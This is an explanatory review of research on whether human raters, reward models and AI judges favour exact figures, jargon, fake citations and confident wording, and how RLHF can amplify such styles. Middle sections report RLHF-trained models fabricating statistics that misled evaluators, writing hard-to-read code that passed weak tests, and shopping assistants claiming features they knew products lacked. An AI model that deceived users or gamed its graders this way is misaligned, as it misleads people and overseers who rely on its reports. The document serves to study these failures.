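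Raters also often give a single rating that combines accuracy with everything else they care about. In the same part of the study, one group marked errors and another rated overall quality. A factual error lowered the quality rating much less than a refusal did.

The reasons behind simple votes are harder to recover. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used a language model to infer them for 18,319 choices between chatbot answers. The inferred reasons included clarity for 48% of the choices, thoroughness for 39% and accuracy for 29%, and many choices had more than one reason. These are guesses, but human raters given the same pairs selected the suggested reason more than 70% of the time. The "accuracy" category also included "precision", so some of the 29% may reflect a liking for exact detail, whether or not it was correct.

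Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't necessarily help, because their general impression of an answer can affect their verdict on its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request and told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked these answers as factually wrong more often than relevant ones. Similarly, when Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to rate accuracy alone, short answers with several major errors scored 955 and short correct ones scored 963, which is practically a tie.

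### Experts and crowdworkers

Hosking and colleagues found several times as many factual errors as their crowdworkers did. They knew what they were testing, so they were not neutral judges, but they probably took more care. Wu and Aji's experts had no special knowledge of the subjects and still noticed major errors far more reliably than crowdworkers. They spent only about two minutes on each comparison, so a little more education and attention may help a lot when the errors are as blatant as Floga.

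Experts can also judge tone more consistently than crowdworkers. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares the two groups' readings of supportive messages. In 48% of the conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. But recognizing a dismissive reply is a different skill from spotting a false claim.

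Raters with professional knowledge can still miss subtle errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers to check each section of chatbot answers to medical questions. They then selected 834 sections that might contain an error, mostly because the first raters had disagreed or GPT-5 had flagged something the raters had passed. Medical experts reviewed these sections, and so did people whose fact-checking skills the recruitment platform had certified.

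In 70% of the comparisons between a first rater and a medical expert, the first rater had accepted a section in which the expert found an error. The reverse happened in under 3%. With fact-checkers as the reviewers, the figures were 64% and 5%. The researchers had selected the sections for signs of error, so these are not general miss rates. The first raters also included people without medical training, so the result doesn't measure how often doctors miss errors. The answers were ordinary chatbot text, and the researchers didn't vary its style. To explain the missed errors, Cecil and Freedman point to how easy it is to overlook a single wrong phrase in a mostly correct passage.

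The reviewers sometimes disagreed with one another too. When two fact-checkers reviewed the same section, they disagreed a third of the time about whether it contained an error. Two medical experts disagreed 19% of the time, and when they agreed, it was nearly always that the section was wrong. They had also read the earlier raters' and GPT-5's comments on the suspected errors, which may have swayed them.

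## Whether reward models and AI judges favour specific detail

Developers often train a reward model on raters' choices or use an AI judge to compare answers. These substitutes may favour a style more or less than human raters do. Researchers have tested them on technical words, layout, fake citations, emotional tone and specific detail, but the tests of specific detail mix figures with technical terms.

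### How a weak preference becomes a strong one

The earlier formula linking raters' choices to scores, 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, a and b. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a popular training dataset for reward models. When only one answer used jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. If the answers didn't differ in any other way, a reward model would match this rate by scoring the one with jargon about 0.18 points higher (ln(0.544/0.456)).

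Putting a gap of 0.18 back into the formula gives 54.4% again, so the scores reproduce the annotators' preference for jargon without exaggerating it. Using the scores to pick a winner does exaggerate it, because the higher score wins every time, and a 54% preference among people becomes a 100% preference in the reward model. This applies only to answers that are otherwise equal. If an error lowers an answer's score by half a point, 0.18 points for jargon won't make up for it. But if the reward model can't detect the error, the flawed answer will win because of its jargon.

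The annotators may not have cared about jargon. Suppose they chose the more accurate answer, and experts, who use more jargon, wrote slightly more than half of the accurate answers. A reward model that can recognize jargon but not accuracy would then predict the annotators' choices best by rewarding jargon.

Some of the choices behind the 54.4% may not have been made by people either. Skywork includes the *OffsetBias* training data, where the "rejected" answer in each pair is the one a language model wrote to be deliberately bad.

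### Jargon in matched pairs

To isolate the effect of jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewriting described earlier. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote its own answer in technical terms for experts, then rewrote that version in everyday words.

Because both versions are rewrites, unrequested changes, such as those in rhythm or polish, largely cancel out. Some won't; for example, a model writing for laypeople may drop a qualification along with a technical term.

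Four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, scored both versions. Three crowdworkers also compared each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The researchers then calculated two measures:

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Here N is the number of pairs, mᵢ is 1 if the reward model prefers the jargon-heavy version of pair i and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is defined the same way for the human majority's preference. Skew is how often the model prefers the jargon-heavy version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. An ideal reward model would have the same skew as people and no miscalibration.

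People chose the jargon-heavy version in 20.9% of pairs. The reward models chose it more often, in 47.5% of pairs, but still did not favour it over the other version.

The reward models also disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. If they had chosen jargon at random 47.5% of the time, they would have disagreed on about 49%, so their scores did not help predict when people would accept jargon.

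In matched pairs, reward models and people preferred structured answers, such as lists, to unstructured ones about equally often. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. Annotators had chosen structured answers only 65.5% of the time in the training data, so comparing the models with that data alone would make them seem to exaggerate the human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is isolated.

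The study covered length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, these five features correlated −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Correlations of those sizes account for about 1% and 13% of the variation in choices. Because the figures average five quite different features, they don't show how jargon alone correlated with either set of choices.

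### Repair with counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither answer contained jargon and used GPT-4o to add jargon to the rejected answer, so that the reward models would train on examples where the plain answer was preferred. They combined 750 of these pairs with 250 ordinary ones.

Further training on counterexamples reduced average miscalibration across the five features from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

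Miscalibration fell reliably for only two of the features, jargon (by 17 points) and vagueness (by 23). The 95% confidence interval for jargon runs from 3 to 31 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The improvement for length could be due to chance, as could the slight increases in miscalibration for structure and flattery.

After the repair, the reward models chose the jargon-heavy version in about 22% of pairs, almost exactly as often as people did. They still disagreed with people on at least a third of the pairs, about as often as two judges would if each independently picked that version about a fifth of the time. The repair seems to have made the models choose jargon less often without making them better at choosing it in the same pairs as people did.

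### Figures and technical terms in the worse answer

Concreteness bias covers figures and citations as well as jargon. *OffsetBias*, which introduced the term, collected cases that AI judges had got wrong, guessed what had misled them and tested each guess on further examples. It counted a guess as a bias if most of the judges did worse on those examples. This identified six biases, for which the researchers assembled 80 test pairs. About 13 pairs per bias is enough to show that a bias exists but too few to measure its size.

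*OffsetBias* also describes a judge trained on 8,504 counterexamples. GPT-4 was poor at writing wrong answers with a chosen bias, so the researchers had it answer a slightly different question or include a particular kind of error. The altered questions tended to produce detailed but off-topic answers. Adding the counterexamples to ordinary training data improved the judge in every category of the benchmarks used.

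*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tests concreteness bias on a larger scale, with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. In pairs of answers that people have already compared, a language model removes specific details from the better answer and adds them to the worse one. The benchmark then measures how many of a judge's correct verdicts become wrong. It tests fake citations and confident wording separately.

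| Judge | Lost to specific detail | Lost to fake citations | Lost to confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General models given a prompt* | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% | 28.2% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0% | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.4% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| *Models trained as judges* | | | |
| Auto-J 13B | 75.1% | 42.4% | 45.5% |
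| Prometheus 7B | 68.6% | 62.5% | 68.4% |
| *Reward models* | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base RM | 38.2% | 11.7% | 20.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B, version 0.2 | 18.3% | 6.6% | 21.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B, V2 | 7.9% | 3.6% | 6.3% |

Specific detail led Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 to reverse only four or five of nearly 290 correct verdicts. It led the two models trained as judges to reverse more than two thirds of theirs, so training a model to judge doesn't protect it from this bias and may even make the bias worse. All seven reward models in the benchmark reversed more correct verdicts because of specific detail than because of fake citations.

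Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, including version 0.2 of the Skywork model. Its successor was trained on more and better-selected choices, and specific detail led it to the wrong verdict less than half as often. The results that Bharadwaj and colleagues report for jargon may therefore overstate the problem in newer reward models.

The benchmark probably overstates how well strong judges perform. After the rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the answers again, and the researchers kept a pair only if Gemini still chose the answer people had preferred. This left 362 of the 500 pairs for specific detail. The check removes pairs in which the added detail really made the worse answer the better one, but it also removes pairs in which the detail led Gemini to the wrong choice, and those are the pairs most likely to mislead other strong models.

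The scores also leave out verdicts that change from wrong to right. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, which is clearly a bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so many of its changes may reflect close calls.

### Fake citations and emotional tone

The judges in JudgeBiasBench date from 2025 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) tested newer judges on citations and tone, but not on figures or technical terms. It compared seven language models, five of them from 2026, with eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The typical language model from 2026 cost 37 times as much per verdict, so the typed models could become common as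 judges.

To test citations, Lukassen and colleagues took a book, web address or quotation that GPT-4 Turbo had invented and added it to the better or the worse answer in a pair. To test tone, they used answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The table shows by how many percentage points the altered answer's share of verdicts rose or fell.

| Judge | Fake citation on the worse answer | Fake citation on the better answer | Emotional tone on the better answer |
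|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −14 | −61 |
| Language models of 2026 (median) | −22 | −36 | −68 |
| Typed decision models (median) | −14 | −26 | −58 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with fake citations, while the newer judges marked them down. People seem to behave more like GPT-3.5 Turbo, since in Li and Aral's experiment invalid references raised their trust. A fake citation is a good reason to doubt an answer, and some of these were easy to doubt, such as one that had Nelson Mandela commenting on the last step in a bird's development. But a judge that rejects a better answer because of a citation at the end may penalise citations in general. Lukassen and colleagues note that only a test with real citations could settle this.

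The effect of a fake citation on a judge's accuracy depends on which answer contains it. When the citation was on the worse answer, the typical typed model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, because avoiding the citation meant choosing the better answer. When it was on the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. JudgeBiasBench always adds specific detail to the worse answer, so a judge biased against detail would get an excellent score. Kimi K2's loss of only 1.4% could therefore mean that it ignores figures and technical terms or that it penalises them.

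The penalty for emotional tone suggests that AI judges favour the lack of emotion in the impersonal, number-heavy style. But the questions came from mathematics and science tests, where an angry or fearful answer is out of place. The rewriting could also make an answer less clear. One angry version includes a question about whether things really have to be spelled out. People did not rate these rewrites, and might have disliked them as much as the AI judges did.

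In the tests of citations and tone, the typical typed model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts without changing its verdict. If a developer used that probability as a reward in training, the citation or tone would affect the result even where the verdict stayed the same.

### Vague, specific and simple answers

Some findings seem to contradict concreteness bias. Reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time in Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists both a "specificity bias" and a "simplification bias" for the same small judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

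The preference for vague answers is compatible with concreteness bias because a "vague" answer in that experiment is one that touches on many aspects of the subject, while the other version, of similar length, explains one aspect in depth. In an example about research on clarifying questions, the vague answer has separate points for data, technology, evaluation, applications and future work, and the deeper one explains how researchers have used particular language models. A judge may prefer the vague answer because it covers more topics, which doesn't show whether the same judge would prefer "25% less gas" to "less gas".

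The human comparison is also weaker for vagueness than for jargon. The vagueness questions required knowledge of language research, so three of the researchers, instead of crowdworkers, did the rating, and they knew what the experiment was about.

An answer can be both specific and simple. Lai and colleagues contrast specific information with general information, and simple explanations with complex ones. "A lid saves 25% of the gas" is both specific and simple, so a judge biased towards both qualities could consistently prefer it to a general account of heat loss.

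Even so, the evidence that this judge has either bias is weak. Lai and colleagues had a larger model rewrite the wrong answer in each pair to display a suspected bias. They counted the bias as real if the judge's error rate rose at all on a set of about 600 pairs. A rewrite with no real effect would pass this test about half the time by chance. Qwen2.5-1.5B was also wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, barely better than chance. The test found 48 biases in this judge, some of which are probably due to chance.

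The method also lacks the second rewrite that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. The larger model rewrote only the wrong answer and was told to aim for clarity, logical flow and persuasiveness. A more specific rewrite and a simpler one could therefore both mislead the judge because they were better written than the original.

The results for a stronger judge, Qwen3-8B, suggest that polish is not the whole explanation. It was wrong on 36.7% of the original pairs and on 46.4% when the wrong answer was rewritten to look more precise. Rewriting the wrong answer to display "moral licensing", in which a show of good ethics excuses bad advice, raised the error rate only to 37.1%, although the same model did both rewrites. More elaborate descriptions raised it to 46.8%, so the apparent precision may have worked mainly by making the answer look fuller. The biases listed for this judge also include a "numerical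 bias", but it is mostly about calculation mistakes and is not evidence that the judge prefers figures.

Larger models can fail on such rewrites too. Lai and colleagues used ten of the small judge's biases to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original pairs to 74.7% on the new ones, and Kimi K2's rose from 27.4% to 56.0%. These figures don't measure how often a judge errs in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had already led another model, Qwen3-32B, to misjudge the pair in both answer orders. The figures also pool all ten biases, so they don't show how many of the errors were due to specific detail.

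## Whether training on human approval teaches the style

A reward model's preferences reach readers through training, where the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how much more common high-scoring answers become. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(reward/β)

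Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the weight of the penalty. The smaller β is, the further the model moves towards whatever earns reward.

### How training can magnify a slight preference

The annotators' 54.4% preference for jargon in the Skywork data corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.176. Suppose a model uses jargon in 20% of its answers, which is odds of 0.25. With β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by e^(0.176/0.1), or about 5.8. This raises the odds to 1.46, so the model now uses jargon in 59% of its answers.

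This illustration assumes that jargon adds the same amount to every answer's score, that answers with and without it are otherwise equally good, that the jargon itself caused the annotators' choices, and that training reaches the optimum. The result also depends heavily on β. With β = 1, the share would rise only to 23%, and with β = 0.02, which Lamparth and colleagues used in an experiment, it would exceed 99%. These values of β mean little without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

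The formula magnifies a preference for accuracy in the same way. With β = 0.1, if the reward model detects an error and lowers the answer's score by half a point, that answer becomes about 150 times less likely than an otherwise equal one.

Average scores don't always predict whether training will make a style more or less common. Suppose 20% of answers have the style and all of them score 0.18, while plain answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 1. With β = 1, the style rises to 23% of answers. With β = 0.1, which means stronger training, the plain answers that score 1 become most of the output, and the style falls to under 1%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the general point that a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of change as training gets stronger.

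A style can also spread when raters don't care about it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes an experiment with a model whose better answers tended to contain a particular bias. The annotators did not prefer the bias, but after training, the share of answers containing it rose from 19.4% to 100%. Simply drawing 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score raised it from 20% to 60%. Numbers could spread in the same way if a model's more accurate answers tended to contain more of them.

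A slight preference for formal academic words may have a large effect on a model's writing. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model from Meta continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The base model had learned only to predict text, while the other had gone through further training by Meta. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 125 times in the other's. The rates for "nuanced" were 0.6 and 51, though 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole sample.

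Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. They had Llama write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that had many of the overused words and one that had few. They recruited 400 participants, mostly from Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4% of the 4,039 choices that remained after exclusions.

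In the formula, a preference of 52.4% with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by only 2.6, far less than the 29-fold rise in "underscore". Meta's raters may have had a stronger preference, or Meta may have used a weaker penalty. The further training also included methods other than preference training, such as instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good responses. Juzek and Ward think preference training is the most plausible cause, but their comparison can't isolate its effect.

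### Wrong answers that people accepted more often

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether this kind of training misleads people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 automatic tests per problem.

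For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This was fairly close to how the evaluators checked programs, which was typically by trying two or three simple tests of their own.

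Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or students, then judged answers to 250 reading questions. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged programs for 250 problems. They could run the code and had ten minutes per problem. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

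| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | False positive rate, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so each comparison is between two wrong answers to the same question. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

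The problem lay in what the reward measured, since training with a reward for actual correctness misled people far less. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because the freelancers used the full three minutes before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The evidence on style comes from examples, because none of these percentages measure it. In one example, the model answered a question about the effects of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, and its answer was wrong in the same way before and after training. Before training, it argued in general terms that publishers would save money and attract more authors. Afterwards, it gave supposed quotations with figures such as $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and a GDP gain of 0.03% for Australia. Wen and colleagues describe this statistical evidence as fabricated.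 An evaluator approved the answer and wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

The example fits the idea that exact figures earn undeserved trust, but the trained model had added quotations and named researchers as well as figures. Its style hadn't become impersonal, since both models' answers began with "I think". The untrained model also tended to make up evidence, but evaluators found its inventions less convincing, partly because some were nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Training thus seems to have made fabrication that was already present more convincing.

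The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate, named parts. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own simple tests, which these programs often passed. Dense technical prose might similarly lead a rater to give up on following the argument and check something easier.

### Stories cut short

A later examination of the code undermines much of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut each story to about a tenth of its usual length. They showed GPT-4o the full and shortened stories, and it judged that the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of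 the story.

Under these conditions the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have identified a correct answer, so training could mainly reward plausible arguments. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter, whether A or B, about 98% of the time. It apparently no longer chose between the answers and had learned only to defend one.

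They then gave both models the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. Reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, no longer occurred.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the stories was essential for learning to answer correctly. But accuracy did not fall, so by their definition there was no reward hacking, even with the faults restored. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to those faults. The definition is also narrow, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance may still be learning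 to sound right.

Their work covers only the reading task with the general reward model, and they didn't ask people to judge the new answers, so it is unknown whether people would have accepted the corrected model's remaining errors more readily. For programming, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't retrain the programming model.

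Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were part of the design, because real raters also have limited information and can't check a long article in the time they have. They added that common training software shortens long inputs and that many companies can't afford to avoid this. The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the language model. A reward model without the story somewhat resembles a hurried rater, although the freelancers could at least search the passage. But hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer doesn't imitate a rater's limits. The 2024 paper also presents the set-up as standard and doesn't mention either restriction.

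The human results still accurately describe what happened to these models. They show that when neither the model nor its grader has access to the truth, training does not reward accuracy but can reward figures, quotations and a consistent argument. The 72% result suggests that a model will learn to be right if it can find the answer and the grader can recognize it, even when the grader also likes a good argument.

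### When only the grader lacks the truth

Another experiment separated what the model knew from what the user could check. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied AI shopping assistants in 1,200 invented scenarios. The user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only prices. The assistant's information said that the cheapest product had the feature, said that it lacked it, or left this unspecified. Liang and colleagues compared assistants before and after RLHF that aimed at immediate user satisfaction. For one of them, Llama-3-8b, the results were:

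| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the assistant had the correct information and still usually claimed the opposite, so false claims can be common even when only the grader lacks the truth. False or unfounded claims were most common when the assistant lacked the information too.

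This training taught a model to make welcome claims, which is different from teaching it to express them in figures. Liang and colleagues also had a language model look for "unverified claims", meaning confident statements without evidence, and these became much more common in the shopping task. But one of their examples, a company's boast of "significant reductions in delivery time", contains no figure. Vague qualifiers such as "studies suggest" and "may help", which the impersonal numeric style avoids, also became more common. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, unverified claims rose by only about 9%. People who labelled a sample of answers agreed with one another little more than chance would predict, so the exact percentages for these categories are uncertain.

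### Confidence after training

Training may also change how sure a model sounds. According to Leng and colleagues, as summarized in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, which trains models to be overconfident. This is the clearest proposed explanation of how a grader's bias could produce an assertive style.

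Training with a reward model doesn't always make a model state more confidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a recent Skywork reward model, and its average stated confidence stayed at 0.80. When they added a penalty for long answers, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but stated confidence rose to 0.84 and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words, and that reward models then score the unhedged answer as confident. The unchanged result without the penalty is weaker evidence because the starting model had already been through Meta's preference training.

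In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a different kind of confidence, the probability that a model assigns to the words of its own answer. They asked five models 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training, which is all the work a developer does on a model after it has learned to predict text. Wrong answers with a probability of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common. Mistral-7B gave 97 of them before post-training and 1,366 after. Right answers with a probability that high also became more common, but by a smaller factor, so the share of Mistral-7B's high-probability answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 25%.

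Part of the increase came from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues removed it, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the untrained models. They tracked one series of models through the stages of training and concluded that both instruction tuning and preference training contribute. But readers don't see the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, and a model can assign 99% to a sentence that begins with "perhaps". The result therefore shows that training makes these probabilities less useful as a warning of errors, not that it makes the wording more assertive.

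Preference training can also make a model less likely to flag its own errors. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model checking its own answers flagged 67.8% of its errors before direct preference optimization (DPO) and about 45% after, although its answers had become more accurate. DPO trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. In this case the better answers were the correct ones, so the drop did not require raters who liked a confident tone.

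Preference training can teach caution as well as assertiveness, depending on what the grader rewards. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an image-description model hedged more after DPO on an AI judge's ratings. Across three tests, forms of "seems to be" became four times as common and forms of "appears to be" twice as common. The paper attributes this to the judge's own preferences.

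Training can make even a trivial habit more or less common, depending on the company. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted long dashes in essays by twelve models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per thousand words, while Llama models used none. The base version of one Llama model used a few, so Meta's post-training had removed them.

### Formal and compressed language

The evidence that training makes language denser is fairly consistent, but it doesn't always show that human approval is the cause. Reinhart and Markey (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, found that instruction-tuned models write in a dense, noun-heavy style regardless of genre conventions, and that base models write more like humans. This suggests that the style comes from a later stage of training, but the cause could be the example answers used in instruction tuning, which someone wrote or selected, as much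 as raters' choices.

When Abdulhai and colleagues asked models to make only minimal edits to student essays, the models still removed 31 to 56% of the pronouns. This shows that finished models tend strongly towards impersonal prose, but without a comparison with base models, it can't show where the tendency came from.

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for features that make sentences hard to read, such as rare word combinations, strings of nouns and the omission of optional words like "that". Most of these features were more common in sentences written by recent leading models than in paraphrases of those sentences. In the Olmo family, whose developers publish models from several stages of training, the effects grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model.

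Clark and colleagues suspect that the style comes from training on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers. That training rewards correct results even if people can't follow the text, and limits on length favour text that fits the most information into the fewest words. Human feedback, by contrast, tends to reward longer answers.

To test the idea, Clark and colleagues trained a small model to turn lists of facts into sentences, with a penalty for length. When there was no penalty for drifting from the starting model, it dropped the optional "that" more than 98% of the time, and it did the same in some kinds of sentence it had not been trained on. Adding a penalty for drift made the shift more gradual. The experiment shows that pressure for brevity can lead a model to drop optional words, but not that this happened in commercial models, whose training the researchers could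 not observe.

Their explanation fits the results from Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, in which people usually chose the plain version over the one with jargon. If raters dislike text that is hard to read, training on their approval should discourage dense prose, and a model might write that way despite human feedback. The trend can be reversed, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower on these difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

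None of these studies measured how often models use exact figures. Clark and colleagues counted grammatical features and word combinations, and Juzek and Ward counted words. Training clearly changes how formal and dense a model's language is, but whether raters' approval makes models use more exact figures must still mostly be inferred from the open-access example.

### Habit or strategy

Suppose training has taught a model to write "25%" where it used to write "about a quarter". This may be a habit the model acquired because answers with exact figures scored well. The formula requires only a habit, since training makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever goes on inside the model. But it may also be a strategy, where the model represents that a reader will find "25%" more convincing and chooses it for that reason.

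A habit of using exact figures and a strategy of using them can look the same in a single answer, but they should differ across situations. A habit would probably persist even when the reader has the data and would spot a false number. A model with a strategy would probably invent figures mainly when its case is weak and the reader can't check them. A developer could also correct a habit more easily, because it wouldn't adapt to new checks.

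Wen and colleagues tested their trained model with a probe, a small program that tries to detect a property such as dishonesty from a model's internal activity. Researchers had earlier deliberately trained another model to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, and a similar probe identified that code almost perfectly. On Wen and colleagues' model, the probe did little better than chance. It may have failed because the model had no internal sign of misleading anyone, or because the probe looked for the wrong sign. A model that has seen only a tenth of a story usually can't know that its answer is wrong, so there would be no knowing deception to detect.

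Research on stated confidence points more directly to habit. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of components that produce a high confidence score whether or not the answer is correct, and that are largely separate from the components that retrieve facts. A model that exaggerated strategically would presumably need to connect the two to exaggerate when it was unsure. However, the study examined only instruction-tuned models, so it can't show whether preference training created this mechanism. It also examined confidence scores, which differ from figures used in an argument.

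The shopping assistants are harder to classify. Liang and colleagues estimated each model's "beliefs" from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers when asked directly. After RLHF, the models' claims to users depended much less on these beliefs, although the beliefs were nearly as accurate as before. Confusion therefore doesn't seem to explain the change, but a general habit of giving good news would produce the same pattern, even if the models took no account of the user.

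Models respond to incentives in their instructions. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, unverified claims rose by about 26 percentage points for both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is the best sign of strategy in these experiments, because a fixed habit would not vary with the assistant's interests. But the conflict of interest came from the prompt, and a model given a salesperson's instructions may simply imitate how salespeople write. The experiment also didn't vary whether the user could check a claim, the comparison that would best distinguish a persuasive strategy from a habit.

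## Dense factual claims in AI persuasion experiments

People can approve of an answer without believing it. Persuasion experiments come closer to measuring belief because they ask people for an opinion before and after they talk to a model. In two large sets of experiments, opinions moved furthest when the model made many fact-checkable claims. The researchers did not vary exact figures or impersonal wording. Because a model that makes more claims also supplies more content, some of the extra persuasion may be earned.

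### A prompt to supply facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for set positions on 707 political issues. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, while *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a summary of the later version, gives 42,357, presumably because many people took part more than once.

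Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to use a particular strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The information prompt, which told it to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion most, by 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Moral appeals did worse than the basic prompt, as did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing.

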